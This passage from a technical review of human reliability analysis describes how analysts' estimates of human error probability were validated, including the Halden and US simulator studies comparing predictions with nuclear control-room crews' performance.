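This is the best early evidence for these methods. The analysts' estimates were compared with rates that did not come from another analyst's model, and ten people used each method, so one unusual analyst could not decide the result. Two other validation exercises in which Kirwan took part, in 1988 and 2000, gave similar results.

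The analysts were much worse at judging when their estimates were right. Boring and colleagues report an overlap of only 23% between the analysts' perceived and actual accuracy, with overconfidence and underconfidence equally common. An analyst's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which estimates to trust.

Smaller tests by other researchers fit the same pattern, though they add less evidence. Maguire used HEART to estimate error rates for aircrew landing, hovering and in transit, and the results came within a factor of ten of rates calculated from US Army safety records. But the calculated rates were partly estimates too, because Maguire had to adjust the records for unreported errors and infer from the number of flights a year how often crews had performed each task.

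Zimolong had 48 people run a simulated factory under twelve combinations of motivation, workload and information load. They failed to stop a machine for maintenance in time on 2.9% of occasions. SLIM gave 3.7% and THERP gave 1.6% or 2.4%, depending on the multiplier, so all three estimates were within a factor of two of the observed rate. But the judges' ranking of the twelve conditions by difficulty matched the results only weakly (a correlation of 0.38). They expected workload to matter most, but motivation and information load mattered more. The judges were not experts in HRA, and participants had some incentive to delay maintenance, so some of the failures may not have been errors. Still, the experiment shows that people can produce a good overall number while being mistaken about what causes the failures, and anyone using their analysis to decide what to fix would have started with the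 wrong factor.

### What "within a factor of ten" means for a decision

An estimate is within a factor of ten if it is between a tenth of the true rate and ten times that rate. If operators skip a step 1 time in 100, any estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 counts as accurate. Analysts measure error in ratios because human error probabilities range over several orders of magnitude. For the same reason, Gibson and Kirwan's *Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases* combines error rates from different studies with a geometric mean, which puts the average of 0.001 and 0.1 at 0.01. The ordinary average is about 0.05 and depends almost entirely on the larger number.

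The usefulness of this accuracy depends on how close the estimate is to the limit. In the earlier example, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the backup pump fails 1 time in 100. Suppose a regulator allows the plant to lose cooling at most once in 20,000 years. The plant meets that limit only if the crew fails to start the pump no more than about 4 times in 100.

If an analyst estimates that the crew fails 1 time in 100, the plant would be expected to lose cooling about once in 50,000 years, which is comfortably within the regulator's limit. But if the estimate is only known to be within a factor of ten, the crew's true failure rate could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The plant could then lose cooling as rarely as once in 91,000 years or as often as once in 9,000, so the regulator cannot tell whether it meets the limit. For the plant to pass even if the true rate were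 ten times the estimate, the estimate would have to be about 4 in 1,000 or less.

Even that margin would not be fully safe, because 28% of the estimates in Kirwan's test were off by more than a factor of ten. Thirty analysts each assessed thirty tasks, so that is roughly 250 of 900 estimates. The estimates that were too low are dangerous because they understate the risk, while those that were too high would lead a plant to spend money on a problem it does not have.

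Accuracy to within a factor of ten is good enough for other purposes, such as deciding where to add a check or improve a procedure. It distinguishes a task that people get wrong 1 time in 10 from one they get wrong 1 time in 10,000.

It also explains much of the apparent conflict with Ispra. The researchers there looked at the whole spread of estimates, while Kirwan reported how many came reasonably close to the true rate. Two estimates can both be within a factor of ten of the true rate and differ from each other a hundredfold. If analysts' errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on the true rate, with 72% of them within a factor of ten, the highest and lowest of fifteen independent estimates would typically differ by a factor of more than 1,000. This calculation is rough, and analysts who share a method probably share some of its errors, which would narrow the spread.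 But Kirwan's level of accuracy would produce roughly the gap seen between the extreme teams at Ispra, which was several orders of magnitude.

### Tasks missing from the test

Kirwan's thirty tasks were mostly typical of maintenance work. They called for practised skills or following known rules, and the researchers left out tasks in which people have to reason through an unfamiliar problem. In the pump example, the results are relevant to whether a technician leaves a valve in the wrong position, or whether an operator who has decided to start the pump turns the wrong switch. They provide very little evidence about whether the crew works out that it needs the pump. The THERP handbook acknowledges that little information was available on errors of interpretation, and the Ispra teams disagreed considerably over the task that required a diagnosis, so there is no good reason to assume that the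 72% figure would hold for diagnosis.

The tests also used tasks for which someone had recorded errors. An error that happens 1 time in 20 soon shows up in a plant's records or a simulator, while one that happens 1 time in 10,000 may never appear. Boring and colleagues doubt that even 1,000 simulator trials could reasonably validate a prediction of 1 in 1,000. Even if that prediction is exactly right, there is a 37% chance of seeing no errors in that many trials. The tests therefore left out tasks without error data, which are the ones where analysts most need the methods.

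Each method had weaknesses within the range the test covered. Analysts using HEART chose different generic task types, which can change the result fiftyfold. Those using THERP and JHEDI divided tasks differently from one another, as the Ispra teams had. Analysts also had trouble assessing rule violations with HEART and rare administrative errors with THERP and JHEDI.

People have nonetheless relied on the result well outside this range. Gibson and Kirwan based CARA, a method for air traffic control, on HEART partly because HEART had been validated. They replaced HEART's general-purpose task types with ones for controllers, and took error rates from air traffic research where they could find them. In a safety case for a landing guidance system, CARA's figures were generally within a factor of ten of HEART's. Gibson and Kirwan call this a positive sign of convergence, but note that it does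 not test the reliability of either method. Some agreement was expected, since CARA uses HEART's formula.

In the Energy Institute's *Guidance on quantified human reliability analysis (QHRA)* (2012), written for the energy and process industries, Jamie Henderson and David Embrey argue that without data from the specific setting, an HEP "can only ever be a best estimate". They add that the real value of an analysis often lies in what the analysts learn about the task. The early tests give this sensible advice only limited support. The Ispra teams disagreed about the structure of the tasks as well as the probabilities, and Zimolong's judges misjudged which conditions mattered. An analyst's explanation therefore needs checking against what people do as much as the number does. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* describes how researchers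 later checked both against nuclear crews in a control-room simulator.

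## Predictions compared with nuclear crews in a simulator

Kirwan's comparison left out tasks that require a diagnosis, and the Ispra organisers did not know how often people failed at the tasks they set. The International HRA Empirical Study (2007 to 2011) addressed both problems. Researchers put licensed control-room crews through simulated accidents, counted how many failed each task, and compared the counts with probabilities that analysts had estimated without seeing the results. The results were meant to help improve the analysts' methods and the guidance on using them (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011, *International HRA Empirical Study*).

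The NRC's final report, *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), says that no major study had previously compared HRA predictions directly with the performance of operating crews in the kinds of accident that PRAs model.

### Fourteen crews and fourteen analyses

The crews worked in a research simulator at Halden, Norway, that reproduces a complete pressurised water reactor plant. All fourteen crews from a two-unit nuclear station took part. The simulator had computer screens instead of the conventional panels in their own control rooms, so they trained on the screens first. Each crew had three people (a shift supervisor, a reactor operator and an assistant), fewer than would respond to a real emergency.

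Every crew went through two types of accident, each in an easy and a hard version. In a tube rupture, one of the thin tubes inside a steam generator breaks, and radioactive water from the reactor leaks into the steam system. The crew has to find and isolate the damaged steam generator, cool the reactor, lower its pressure, and stop the emergency pumps. In a loss of feedwater, the steam generators lose the water they need to carry heat away from the reactor. The easy versions resembled routine training. In the hard versions, other equipment also failed and some instruments gave false readings or none.

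The organisers defined fifteen human failure events (HFEs), nine for the tube rupture and six for the loss of feedwater. Most had a deadline that the researchers could check against the simulator's logs. For example, the first tube-rupture HFE was a crew's failure to isolate the damaged steam generator within 20 minutes of the rupture, or 25 minutes in the hard version.

Thirteen teams of analysts produced fourteen analyses, because one Czech team used two methods. Together they used most of the approaches described earlier, including THERP, ASEP, HEART, SPAR-H, decision trees, ATHEANA and MERMOS. For each event, a team estimated the human error probability (HEP), named the performance-shaping factors (PSFs) it expected to matter, and described how a crew might go wrong. All the teams received the same information on the accidents, the procedures, the crews' training and the control room.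 They could ask questions, and the organisers sent the answers to every team.

The crews did not know which accidents they would face. The Halden staff analysed the crews' performance using logs, video and interviews, without seeing the predictions. A separate group of assessors reviewed the predictions before learning how the crews had done. The blinding was weaker in the second half of the study, because the teams made their loss-of-feedwater predictions after a workshop where they had discussed how the crews behaved in the tube ruptures.

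### A loss of feedwater with two false gauges

The hard loss-of-feedwater accident shows how trained crews with a written procedure can fail. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and the steam generators remove that heat by boiling water. If nobody can restore the feedwater that supplies them, the steam generators boil dry. The only other way to cool the reactor is "bleed and feed", in which the crew pumps water into the reactor's own cooling circuit and opens relief valves to let the heat out. In this accident, the crew had to start bleed and feed before the steam generators were empty.

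Under the emergency procedure, a crew tries to restore feedwater until the level falls below 12% in two of the three steam generators, or until the pressure in the reactor circuit gets too high. The crew then starts bleed and feed. But in the hard version, two of the three level gauges stuck, one at 14% and the other at 16%, and still showed those levels when the steam generators were empty. A crew that waited for two readings below 12% would never have seen them.

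The organisers also gave the crews a reason to keep trying to restore feedwater. One pump was still running, and the procedure has the crew lower the pressure in the steam generators to less than 35 bar so that this pump can push water in. The pump normally delivers about 40 bar, but a fault had reduced this to only about 26. The crews were therefore occupied with a complicated step that could not work before the steam generators were empty. The assistant, who normally watches the water levels, was also covering for an absent colleague. The crews practised bleed and feed only once every six years, and normally with working gauges.

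A careful observer could still have found the fault, because there was no reason for two steam generators to stop emptying while the third continued. Seven of the ten crews with usable results did not act on it in time. Three of the seven read the current levels without displaying the trends. Two displayed the trends but were too absorbed in the procedure to think about them. The other two suspected the gauges but kept working on the feedwater. In one of those crews, the operators thought the readings were wrong and the shift supervisor disagreed.

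Of the three crews that succeeded, only one did so by spotting the false readings. Its reactor operator persuaded the supervisor to start bleed and feed when the level was down to 3%. The crew had been slow to lower the pressure, which gave it extra time. The other two started bleed and feed because their earlier actions had made the pressure in the reactor circuit too high. One had switched on the emergency pumps while hesitating over which procedure to use, and the other had not managed to lower the steam generators' pressure.

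A former shift supervisor rated each crew's performance from 1 to 5. He or she gave a 1 to the crew that spotted the false readings, because it had waited too long after finding the fault, and a 4 to one of the two crews that succeeded by chance. The count of seven failures in ten is correct under the event's definition, but it is a poor guide to which crews understood the accident. A human error probability (HEP) has the same limitation, since it averages over crews that reach the same outcome in very different ways.

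### How often the crews failed

The table lists the twelve events for which the researchers had separate failure counts, ordered within each accident from hardest to easiest in the researchers' judgment.

| Accident | Task | Version | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube rupture | Shut off a leaking valve that reads "closed" | Hard | 7 of 7 |
| Tube rupture | Isolate the damaged steam generator | Hard | 7 of 14 |
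| Tube rupture | Lower the reactor pressure | Hard | 2 of 14 |
| Tube rupture | Lower the reactor pressure | Easy | 1 of 14 |
| Tube rupture | Isolate the damaged steam generator | Easy | 1 of 14 |
| Tube rupture | Cool the reactor | Easy | 1 of 14 |
| Tube rupture | Cool the reactor | Hard | 0 of 14 |
| Tube rupture | Shut off a leaking valve that reads "open" | Hard | 0 of 7 |
| Tube rupture | Stop the emergency pumps | Easy | 0 of 14 |
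| Loss of feedwater | Start bleed and feed before the steam generators are empty | Hard | 7 of 10 |
| Loss of feedwater | Start it within 25 minutes after that, having missed the first deadline | Hard | 0 of 7 |
| Loss of feedwater | Start bleed and feed before the steam generators are empty | Easy | 0 of 10 |

Every crew met the first deadline in the easy loss-of-feedwater scenario, so no crew was tested against the later one. The last two of the fifteen events combined the two deadlines, and no crew missed both.

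The two valve events differ only in what the indicator showed. In both, a relief valve had a slight leak after the crew closed it, and the crew had five minutes to order a second valve shut. All seven crews that saw "open" gave the order in time, and none of the seven that saw "closed" did. The leak would have shown up in other readings, but the crews, following the procedure, had already moved on to the next step.

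All fourteen crews isolated the damaged steam generator in the easy version, an event coded HFE-1A, but one took longer than the 20 minutes allowed, which counts as a failure under the event's definition. Another four had less than two minutes to spare, according to the comments in the NRC report's detailed table. That table and a later paper on the same data, *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016), both list one failure in fourteen. The NRC report's summary states that all crews accomplished the task, which is correct only if the time limit is ignored.

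### What fourteen crews can show about a probability

If no crew fails in fourteen runs, the true failure probability is clearly not 0.5, but it could be 0.05 or 0.0005. The researchers used Bayes' rule to find which HEPs were consistent with each count. They started with a distribution of possible HEPs, called a prior, and updated it with the number of failures.

For the loss of feedwater they used the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for someone who wants to assume little in advance. It is a beta distribution, in which the density at a failure probability *p* is proportional to

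*p*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁻¹,

with *a* and *b* both equal to 0.5. If *f* out of *n* crews fail, Bayes' rule multiplies this by *p*ᶠ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᶠ. The result is another beta distribution, with *a* = *f* + 0.5 and *b* = *n* − *f* + 0.5. In effect, the analyst adds half a failure and half a success to the real counts. The uncertainty bounds are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the new distribution.

| Crews that failed | *a* | *b* | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
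|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 7 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.77 | nearly 1 |
| 7 of 10 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 7 of 14 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 of 14 | 1.5 | 13.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0 of 14 | 0.5 | 14.5 | 0.0001 | 0.13 |

The researchers used a different prior for the tube ruptures, but *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* reports that the two priors gave roughly the same bounds.

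When half the crews fail, the bounds differ by a little more than a factor of two, so an estimate of 0.02 is plainly wrong. When none of the fourteen crews fails, the bounds differ by a factor of about 1,000. One analyst could estimate 1 in 5,000 and another 1 in 10, and the results would be consistent with both estimates. The NRC concludes that the data are not strong evidence about human error probabilities much below 0.05 to 0.1, although analysts often have to estimate much smaller ones.

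Testing more crews would lower the upper bound only slowly. With the same prior, about 1,900 crews in a row would have to succeed before it fell below 1 in 1,000, and the whole station had fourteen. The lower bound is even less informative. It comes from the prior, because a run of successes can never rule out a smaller failure probability. A flat prior, which treats every value of *p* as equally likely at the start, would raise the lower bound for 0 failures in 14 roughly 25 times, to about 0.003, but would raise the upper bound only from 0.13 to 0.18.

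The researchers also ranked the events by difficulty, because the failure counts did not distinguish the easier ones. They considered near misses and the trouble crews had before succeeding. For example, no crew failed at cooling the reactor in the hard tube rupture or at stopping the emergency pumps in the easy one. But four crews had problems with the cooling and none with the pumps, so cooling ranked as harder. The ranking was partly subjective, but the researchers did not adjust it to fit the predictions.

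### How far apart the estimates were

All the teams had detailed descriptions of the same precisely defined events, but their estimates still varied widely. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* excludes the highest and lowest estimates for each event and reports that the rest spanned 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 30 to 100) for the tube ruptures and about one order of magnitude for the loss of feedwater.

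Excluding the most extreme estimates makes the methods look more consistent than they would be in practice. A plant usually commissions one analysis, and nobody can tell from a single estimate whether it is an outlier. At least one of the most extreme estimates came from an incorrect assumption, and such errors also occur in real assessments.

The smaller spread for the loss of feedwater does not show that the analysts had become more accurate. They had learned about the crews at the workshop, which probably helped. But many teams used the same THERP equations for the later deadline, which would have made their estimates more similar. They also had fewer opportunities to diverge, because all the loss-of-feedwater events concerned bleed and feed, while the tube rupture involved a series of different tasks.

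Some of the disagreement came from how the teams classified the same difficulty. Two teams used SPAR-H, the only method that more than one team applied. One team took SPAR-H's factor for displays and controls to cover failed instruments, and the other thought it covered only control room design. The choice matters because that factor has a larger maximum multiplier than the one for complexity.

### Hard events underestimated

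Many teams gave HEPs below the lower bound for the three hardest events: the leaking valve that read "closed", the damaged steam generator without radiation readings, and bleed and feed with two false gauges. A team from the National Autonomous University of Mexico, using ASEP, estimated 0.025 for the valve, but all seven crews failed. A team from the NRC, using ASEP with THERP, estimated 0.02 for isolating the steam generator. If 0.02 were correct, the chance of seven or more failures in fourteen would be less than one in 100 million.

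Both teams had used ASEP's option of leaving out diagnosis once a crew is in the right procedure. SPAR-H and the decision trees have the same option, and the decision-tree team took it for several tube-rupture events. This fails because crews may still have to diagnose the accident while following a procedure. In the hard tube rupture, the procedure sends a crew to the right instructions if radiation is high, but the radiation readings were missing, so most crews had to work out from a rising water level that a tube had broken. The NRC concludes that analysts should always consider the thinking that crews do while following a procedure.

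Other teams recognised the difficulties but barely reflected them in their HEPs. In some analyses, the descriptions ranged from no real difficulty to several distinct ways of failing, yet the HEPs for those events were within a factor of two or three of one another. The teams could have found this mismatch by ranking the events by HEP and comparing the ranking with their own descriptions. Several teams admitted that they had made only a limited check of this kind, possibly more limited than in a real PRA.

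Some of the apparent bias comes from the design of the test. The study could detect underestimates mainly for hard tasks and overestimates mainly for easy ones. If every crew fails a task, any error in the estimate has to be an underestimate, and if no crew fails, an estimate can be far too low without the results revealing it. An estimate of 0.025 for a task that every crew failed is still too low, but the results cannot show whether analysts underestimate human error in general.

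How accurate the estimates appear also depends on the standard used. Most teams put the chance of missing the first bleed-and-feed deadline in the hard version above 0.1. Seven of the ten crews missed it, so these estimates would count as accurate by Kirwan's standard of a factor of ten, even though many were below the lower bound of 0.44. A factor of ten is a lenient test for common failures, because an analyst who estimates 0.1 would pass it here despite expecting nine in ten crews to succeed.

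### Rankings and cautious methods

For many decisions, analysts only need to know which failures are more likely than others. Taken together, the fourteen analyses ranked the tube-rupture events fairly well. The typical estimates were in the right order for the four hardest events but barely differed among the five easier ones. Individual analyses were less reliable, so someone who has only one cannot count on a ranking as good as the combined one. Their rankings differed, and many did not match the difficulty that the researchers observed. Some analyses gave similar HEPs to events that most crews failed and events that no crew failed.

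Analysts and regulators also count on some simple methods to be conservative, meaning that if the methods are wrong, they should overestimate the chance of failure. Conservative methods are useful for screening, because an event needs no further analysis if even a pessimistic estimate of its probability is too small to matter. ASEP's developer justified its simplicity partly by claiming that it would generally give conservative HEPs.

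No method in the study was reliably conservative, and simple methods were no more conservative overall than detailed ones. The method that gave the highest estimate for one event could give one of the lowest for another. The Mexican team, which used ASEP, erred in both directions. It estimated 0.025 for the valve event, which every crew failed. For the later bleed-and-feed deadline in the hard version, it estimated 0.312, which is above the upper bound, and no crew failed. An engineer who used ASEP for screening could have dismissed the valve event, the most dangerous on the list, and spent time on the bleed-and-feed event instead.

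Kirwan found that some methods were more conservative than others, but only on average over ten analysts per method, and mostly on routine tasks. At Halden, nearly every method had only one team, and a decision such as whether to count diagnosis could change the result more than the choice of method. A method might still be conservative on average, but screening requires it to be conservative for each event, and the Halden results give no reason to expect that.

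### A second chance after a failure

The loss of feedwater also tested how analysts treat dependence between tasks. Most teams used equations based on THERP, which can only raise the estimated chance of failing a task after an earlier failure, so they tended to predict that a crew that had missed the first deadline for bleed and feed would probably miss the second too. But all seven crews that missed the first deadline in the hard version met the second, though one had only a minute to spare.

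The situation had become easier to understand. With the steam generators empty, all three level readings were flat lines at different heights, which made the faulty gauges easier to recognise. If a crew had got water flowing from the weak pump, the organisers switched the pump off so that it no longer distracted the crew. The crews also had more time to think. The information reaching them had changed, but the fixed connections that THERP analysts look for, such as the same crew, procedure and location, had not.

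The results from seven crews are enough to cast serious doubt on THERP's higher levels of dependence in this case. At high dependence, each crew would have had at least a 50% chance of failing again, so the chance of all seven succeeding would have been less than 1 in 100. Moderate dependence is harder to rule out, because it would have produced seven successes about one time in three. The NRC leaves open whether missing the first deadline helped the crews or the situation simply improved. It also notes that the results may differ for other pairs of tasks. A crew that has misread the accident and receives no new evidence could easily fail twice.

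### Good descriptions and poor numbers

Analysts using ATHEANA and MERMOS, who write accounts of how an accident could mislead a crew, often anticipated what the crews did. They were better at finding problems of judgement than analysts who chose from a fixed list of PSFs. Those lists sometimes had no suitable entry. For example, a workload factor might cover the task itself but not a competing task such as trying to restore feedwater. The fixed-list methods were generally better at modelling how crews carry out a response once they have chosen it.

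The better descriptions did not consistently produce better HEPs. Both methods rely on judgement to turn an account of failure into a probability. The ATHEANA team's numbers matched poorly for most tube-rupture events, but closely for the loss of feedwater, after the team had learned how these crews behaved. One member of the team was a former trainer who could recall roughly how often crews had made a given mistake in hundreds of training sessions. Such experience may have contributed more to the numbers than the method did, and another panel might not have it.

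Conversely, some analysts who used fixed lists arrived at reasonable HEPs, mostly for easy events, without identifying the factors that affected the crews. Zimolong's judges had done something similar with their simulated factory. A reasonable HEP is therefore weak evidence that the analyst understands the task, and vice versa.

Most methods also assume a typical crew, but the crews at Halden varied a great deal. They entered procedures at different times, took different routes through them, and divided up the work differently. An early choice could change the state of the plant and so the problem the crew faced later. ATHEANA and MERMOS can represent this variation, but analysts can seldom watch enough crews to know which differences matter.

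### What the study supports

The failure rates at Halden are higher than a PRA would normally use for similar events. In a PRA, failure usually means the plant has reached a worse state that the crew cannot undo, but the Halden organisers based many of their deadlines on how quickly trainers expected crews to act. All seven crews that missed the deadline for isolating the damaged steam generator in the hard version isolated it later. The second bleed-and-feed deadline was an average estimate of when core damage would begin, and the simulator could not show whether a real core would have survived. These differences make a count such as 7 in 14 unsuitable as the failure rate for a real plant, but they do not explain the analysts' errors, since the analysts estimated the same events with the same deadlines.

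The accidents were also much harder than most in a PRA, and the crews were understaffed and using unfamiliar screens. Stress in a simulator may differ from stress in a real emergency. All the crews came from one station, and the study covered only control-room work, so it provides no direct evidence about maintenance errors.

The analysts also could not visit the plant, interview operators or watch a crew walk through the task, as they normally would. This probably hurt ATHEANA's estimates most, because the method depends on people who know the plant. Better access might have improved the estimates, but many of the worst ones came from leaving out diagnosis, even though the analysts had the procedures.

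The NRC concludes that HRA has some ability to predict how crews will perform but needs important improvements, and it attributes the weaknesses more to a lack of robustness than to poor overall validity. The analysts anticipated many of the crews' real difficulties and, as a group, recognised most of the hardest events, so HRA is useful for finding weak points in a procedure or a control room. The evidence for the probabilities is much weaker. They varied widely between teams of analysts, were too low where many crews failed, and could hardly be tested with the data where failures were rare.

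Nearly every method had only one team applying it, so the researchers also could not tell how much of a bad estimate came from the method and how much from the team. They therefore ran a follow-up study at an American plant, in which several teams applied the same method.

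## Different analysts using the same method

In the American follow-up study, at least two teams applied each method. If two teams using the same method produce estimates that differ tenfold, the choice of method cannot explain the difference. According to *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, comparing such teams helped the researchers separate a method's strengths and weaknesses from the effects of the analysts.

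### Nine teams and four crews

*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) compared analyses by nine teams. Two teams used ASEP, two SPAR-H, and two ATHEANA. The other three used cause-based decision trees (CBDT) with a time curve, though one of them combined the trees with parts of THERP and ASEP.

The analysts also had access to a plant, which those at Halden lacked. Each team spent two days at the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant, where it toured the simulator and watched a crew train. It then held two two-hour interviews with different trainers. Four licensed crews later went through three accidents on the plant's training simulator, which had the conventional panels they were used to. As at Halden, the people who studied the crews did not know what the analysts had predicted.

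In the first accident, the steam generators lost their feedwater. One emergency pump appeared to be supplying water, but an open valve was diverting the flow, and the control room had no indicator for that valve. Each crew had to start bleed and feed within 45 minutes of shutting down the reactor, and all four did so within 18. The plant had experienced this valve fault before and had trained its crews on it, which helped.

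A tube then broke in a steam generator that the crew was refilling. The rising water level looked like the result of the refilling, so the leak was hard to notice. Each crew had 40 minutes to isolate the steam generator and control its pressure. Three of the four crews failed, but two of those three only missed the deadline and still kept the pressure low enough to prevent a relief valve from opening, which was the purpose of the task.

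The second accident began with the failure of an electrical panel, which set off many alarms. The large pumps that circulate water through the reactor then lost all cooling to their seals. Each crew had seven to nine minutes to stop these pumps and start a smaller one to cool the seals before they got too hot. The crews were busy with the alarms and took four to six minutes to notice the problem. All four crews stopped the large pumps, but none started the small one.

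The third accident was an ordinary tube rupture that the crews had two to three hours to deal with. One crew missed it because of a simulator fault, and the other three succeeded.

| Task | Crews that failed | Uncertainty bounds | Spread of the nine estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the pump seals | 4 of 4 | 0.64 to nearly 1 | 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude |
| Isolate the hidden tube rupture | 3 of 4 | 0.35 to 0.95 | 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude |
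| Start bleed and feed | 0 of 4 | 0.0005 to 0.36 | 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude |
| Isolate the ordinary tube rupture | 0 of 3 | 0.0006 to 0.44 | about 3 orders of magnitude |

As at Halden, the results cannot show which analyst team was right about the tasks that no crew failed, but the researchers could compare the teams with one another even with few crews.

Estimates from teams that used the same method generally differed by a factor of ten or less. The main exception for the harder events was a decision-tree team that misunderstood the definition of the hidden tube rupture and gave a far too low estimate for it. Forester and colleagues set this estimate aside when judging the method's consistency. That is fair to the method, but a plant that had hired only that team would have had no second estimate to reveal the mistake.

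### Why the easiest event had the widest spread

All nine teams correctly judged the ordinary tube rupture to be the easiest event, yet their estimates of how often crews would fail at it differed by a factor of about 1,000. Much of this gap came from two very low estimates, one from a SPAR-H team and one from an ATHEANA team.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A probability cannot be greater than 1, so if one team expects half the crews to fail, a more pessimistic team can at most double that figure. Low estimates have no similar limit, so two analysts who both think crews will almost never fail could write 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

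Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, suggest that another reason is the lack of an agreed baseline in HRA for how often people fail when conditions are good. Analysts can base their estimate for a hard event on particular problems, such as a short deadline or a hidden leak, but their estimate for an easy event depends on how much credit they give for the absence of problems.

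One of the two SPAR-H teams judged that the tube rupture was unusually easy to diagnose and that the crew had extra time, so it multiplied SPAR-H's base rate of 0.01 by 0.1 for each. The other team chose the highest multiplier for complexity, which is 5, and did not lower the rate for time, although it recognised that the crew had enough. If all other factors were normal, the first team's failure probability would be 0.0001 and the second's 0.05, a 500-fold difference. Forester and colleagues thought the second team's complexity rating was hard to justify, because this was a standard accident that crews often practised.

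One of the ATHEANA teams estimated the probability of failure mainly by comparing the time a crew would need with the time it had. In two cases the crew always had enough time, so the comparison produced no failures. The team then added an allowance for failures with "unexplained reasons", and such an allowance is almost entirely a matter of judgement.

The wide spread for the ordinary tube rupture may be more typical of real assessments than the narrower spreads for the other events. Forester and colleagues say that the three harder tasks were much more difficult than many of those in a standard PRA. Analysts therefore spend much of their time on events with low failure probabilities, where they are likely to disagree most and where simulator results are least useful for correcting their estimates.

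Analysts can also agree when there is no evidence that their estimates are right. The teams estimated the probability of failure for one more event, in which the crew waits for the reactor to shut down automatically and then has only 13 minutes to start bleed and feed. Eight of the nine estimates were within a factor of ten of one another, and the two ATHEANA teams gave the same figure. No crew waited for the automatic shutdown, so nobody knows how accurate these estimates were.

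### Similar totals for different reasons

Most of these methods add the probability of a wrong diagnosis to the probability of a mistake in the response, so two teams can reach similar totals while disagreeing about what is likely to go wrong.

The two ASEP teams agreed fairly well about which events were harder, though one was consistently more optimistic. But for bleed and feed, the first team put the chance of a wrong diagnosis at about 1 in 75, while the second put it at 1 in 25,000. Nearly all of the second team's total came from mistakes in carrying out the response, which is hard to believe for an accident that begins with a misleading flow reading. The first team's analysis might lead a plant to train its crews to question that reading, while the second's might lead it to relabel its switches, which wouldn't address the problem.

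Some of the decision-tree teams correctly identified the procedures as a weakness, but for the wrong reason. They were concerned about the wording, such as instructions containing "not" or "and/or", whereas the crews had trouble getting to the right instructions. In the hidden tube rupture, three crews realised that a tube had broken but had to continue with procedures that took priority over the one for tube ruptures.

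Forester and colleagues conclude that some of the agreement between teams may have been "somewhat serendipitous". If two teams reach the same HEP for different reasons, a reviewer should have less confidence in both analyses, because at least one team has probably misunderstood the task.

### Causes of disagreement

As at Ispra, the teams divided tasks differently. For the ordinary tube rupture, one team using the decision-tree method calculated error probabilities for 14 separate actions, while another calculated them for only two. Teams using THERP's tables also disagreed about whether each action could fail in two ways (the operator forgets it or does it wrongly) or only one.

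Analysts using ASEP can choose between its own rules and THERP's for the response. The team that chose THERP's rules got probabilities about ten times higher than the team that used ASEP's, although ASEP's rules are supposed to be more cautious. This seems to be partly because the THERP team counted more steps.

Estimates of time had an even larger effect. For bleed and feed, one ASEP team calculated that the crew would have 23 minutes for diagnosis, and the other calculated 36. On ASEP's standard curve, those times correspond to failure probabilities of 0.013 and 0.0005. The second team also credited the crews with good training and used a more favourable curve, which lowered its figure to 0.00004. The teams' final results differed more than 300-fold, mostly because they disagreed about which procedure steps would take up the crew's time.

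The decision-tree teams tended to underestimate how long crews would take. One team estimated that isolating the hidden tube rupture would take 15 minutes, but the crews took between 34 minutes and more than an hour. These teams mostly added up the time needed to read the procedure and carry out its steps, and did not explicitly allow for distractions or other tasks the crews had to do at the same time.

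The interviews were supposed to make the analyses more realistic, but the teams came away with different impressions. One team had done little analysis of its own before asking about the pump seals. A trainer said that crews would manage the task in time, and the team gave it a low HEP. Another team had prepared thoroughly, but a trainer also persuaded it that the task was easy. A third team asked the trainers to go through the accident step by step, and concluded that crews would have more trouble. All four crews failed, so the third team's approach worked best. Trainers may find it hard to judge an unfamiliar accident until they have worked through the details, so other analysts could easily improve their interviews in the same way.

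Teams also interpreted the same information differently. Both ASEP teams heard that the crews had relevant training for the 13-minute version of bleed and feed. One team decided the accident was too difficult for the training to help much and gave a very high probability of a wrong diagnosis. The other took the training into account and gave a fairly low probability.

The two SPAR-H teams assigned the same difficulty to different factors, as their counterparts at Halden had done. One team counted the misleading flow reading as complexity (largest multiplier 5), and the other counted it as a display problem (largest multiplier 50). SPAR-H's guidance does not clearly rule out either choice.

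Teams disagreed in similar ways when answering the decision trees' fixed questions. One question is whether the crew's indications are accurate. In the hidden tube rupture, the instruments worked correctly but gave a misleading picture. One team called the indications inaccurate, which added 0.06 to the HEP, while another called them accurate, which added almost nothing. For the crew's workload, one team chose "high", another chose "low", and the third chose "medium", which was not one of the options.

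Teams also disagreed about whether a crew would notice and correct its own mistakes. Only one of the three decision-tree teams gave credit for this when estimating failures of diagnosis. One of the others left it out to be cautious. This is reasonable if the analyst explains it, but a reader comparing two HEPs may mistake a difference in caution for a difference in risk.

Some analysts went beyond a method's instructions because the method left out things they thought were important. For example, one ASEP team examined how the procedures could delay a diagnosis, which ASEP does not require. Its description of the accidents matched the crews' behaviour better than the other ASEP team's did. Such additions can improve an analysis, but they also make the result depend more on who does it.

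More work did not reliably lead to better numbers. One ATHEANA team spent 250 hours on its analysis and the other spent 90. Both teams' estimates for the pump seals were too low, and the team that spent longer was further off. One of the SPAR-H teams, which included someone with experience of nuclear operations, mapped the crews' decisions in detail and understood the accidents well. Yet its HEPs for the ordinary tube rupture were hardly different from its HEPs for the tasks that most crews failed.

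Comparing its HEPs with its own descriptions might have alerted that team to the problem. The more thorough ATHEANA team did make this comparison. It had expected the hidden tube rupture to be harder than protecting the pump seals, but its calculations gave the opposite result, so it changed its mind. The crews' results later supported the new ranking, but the check could not have caught an error in the calculation, because the team had trusted the calculation over its own judgement.

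### Why the teams agreed better than expected

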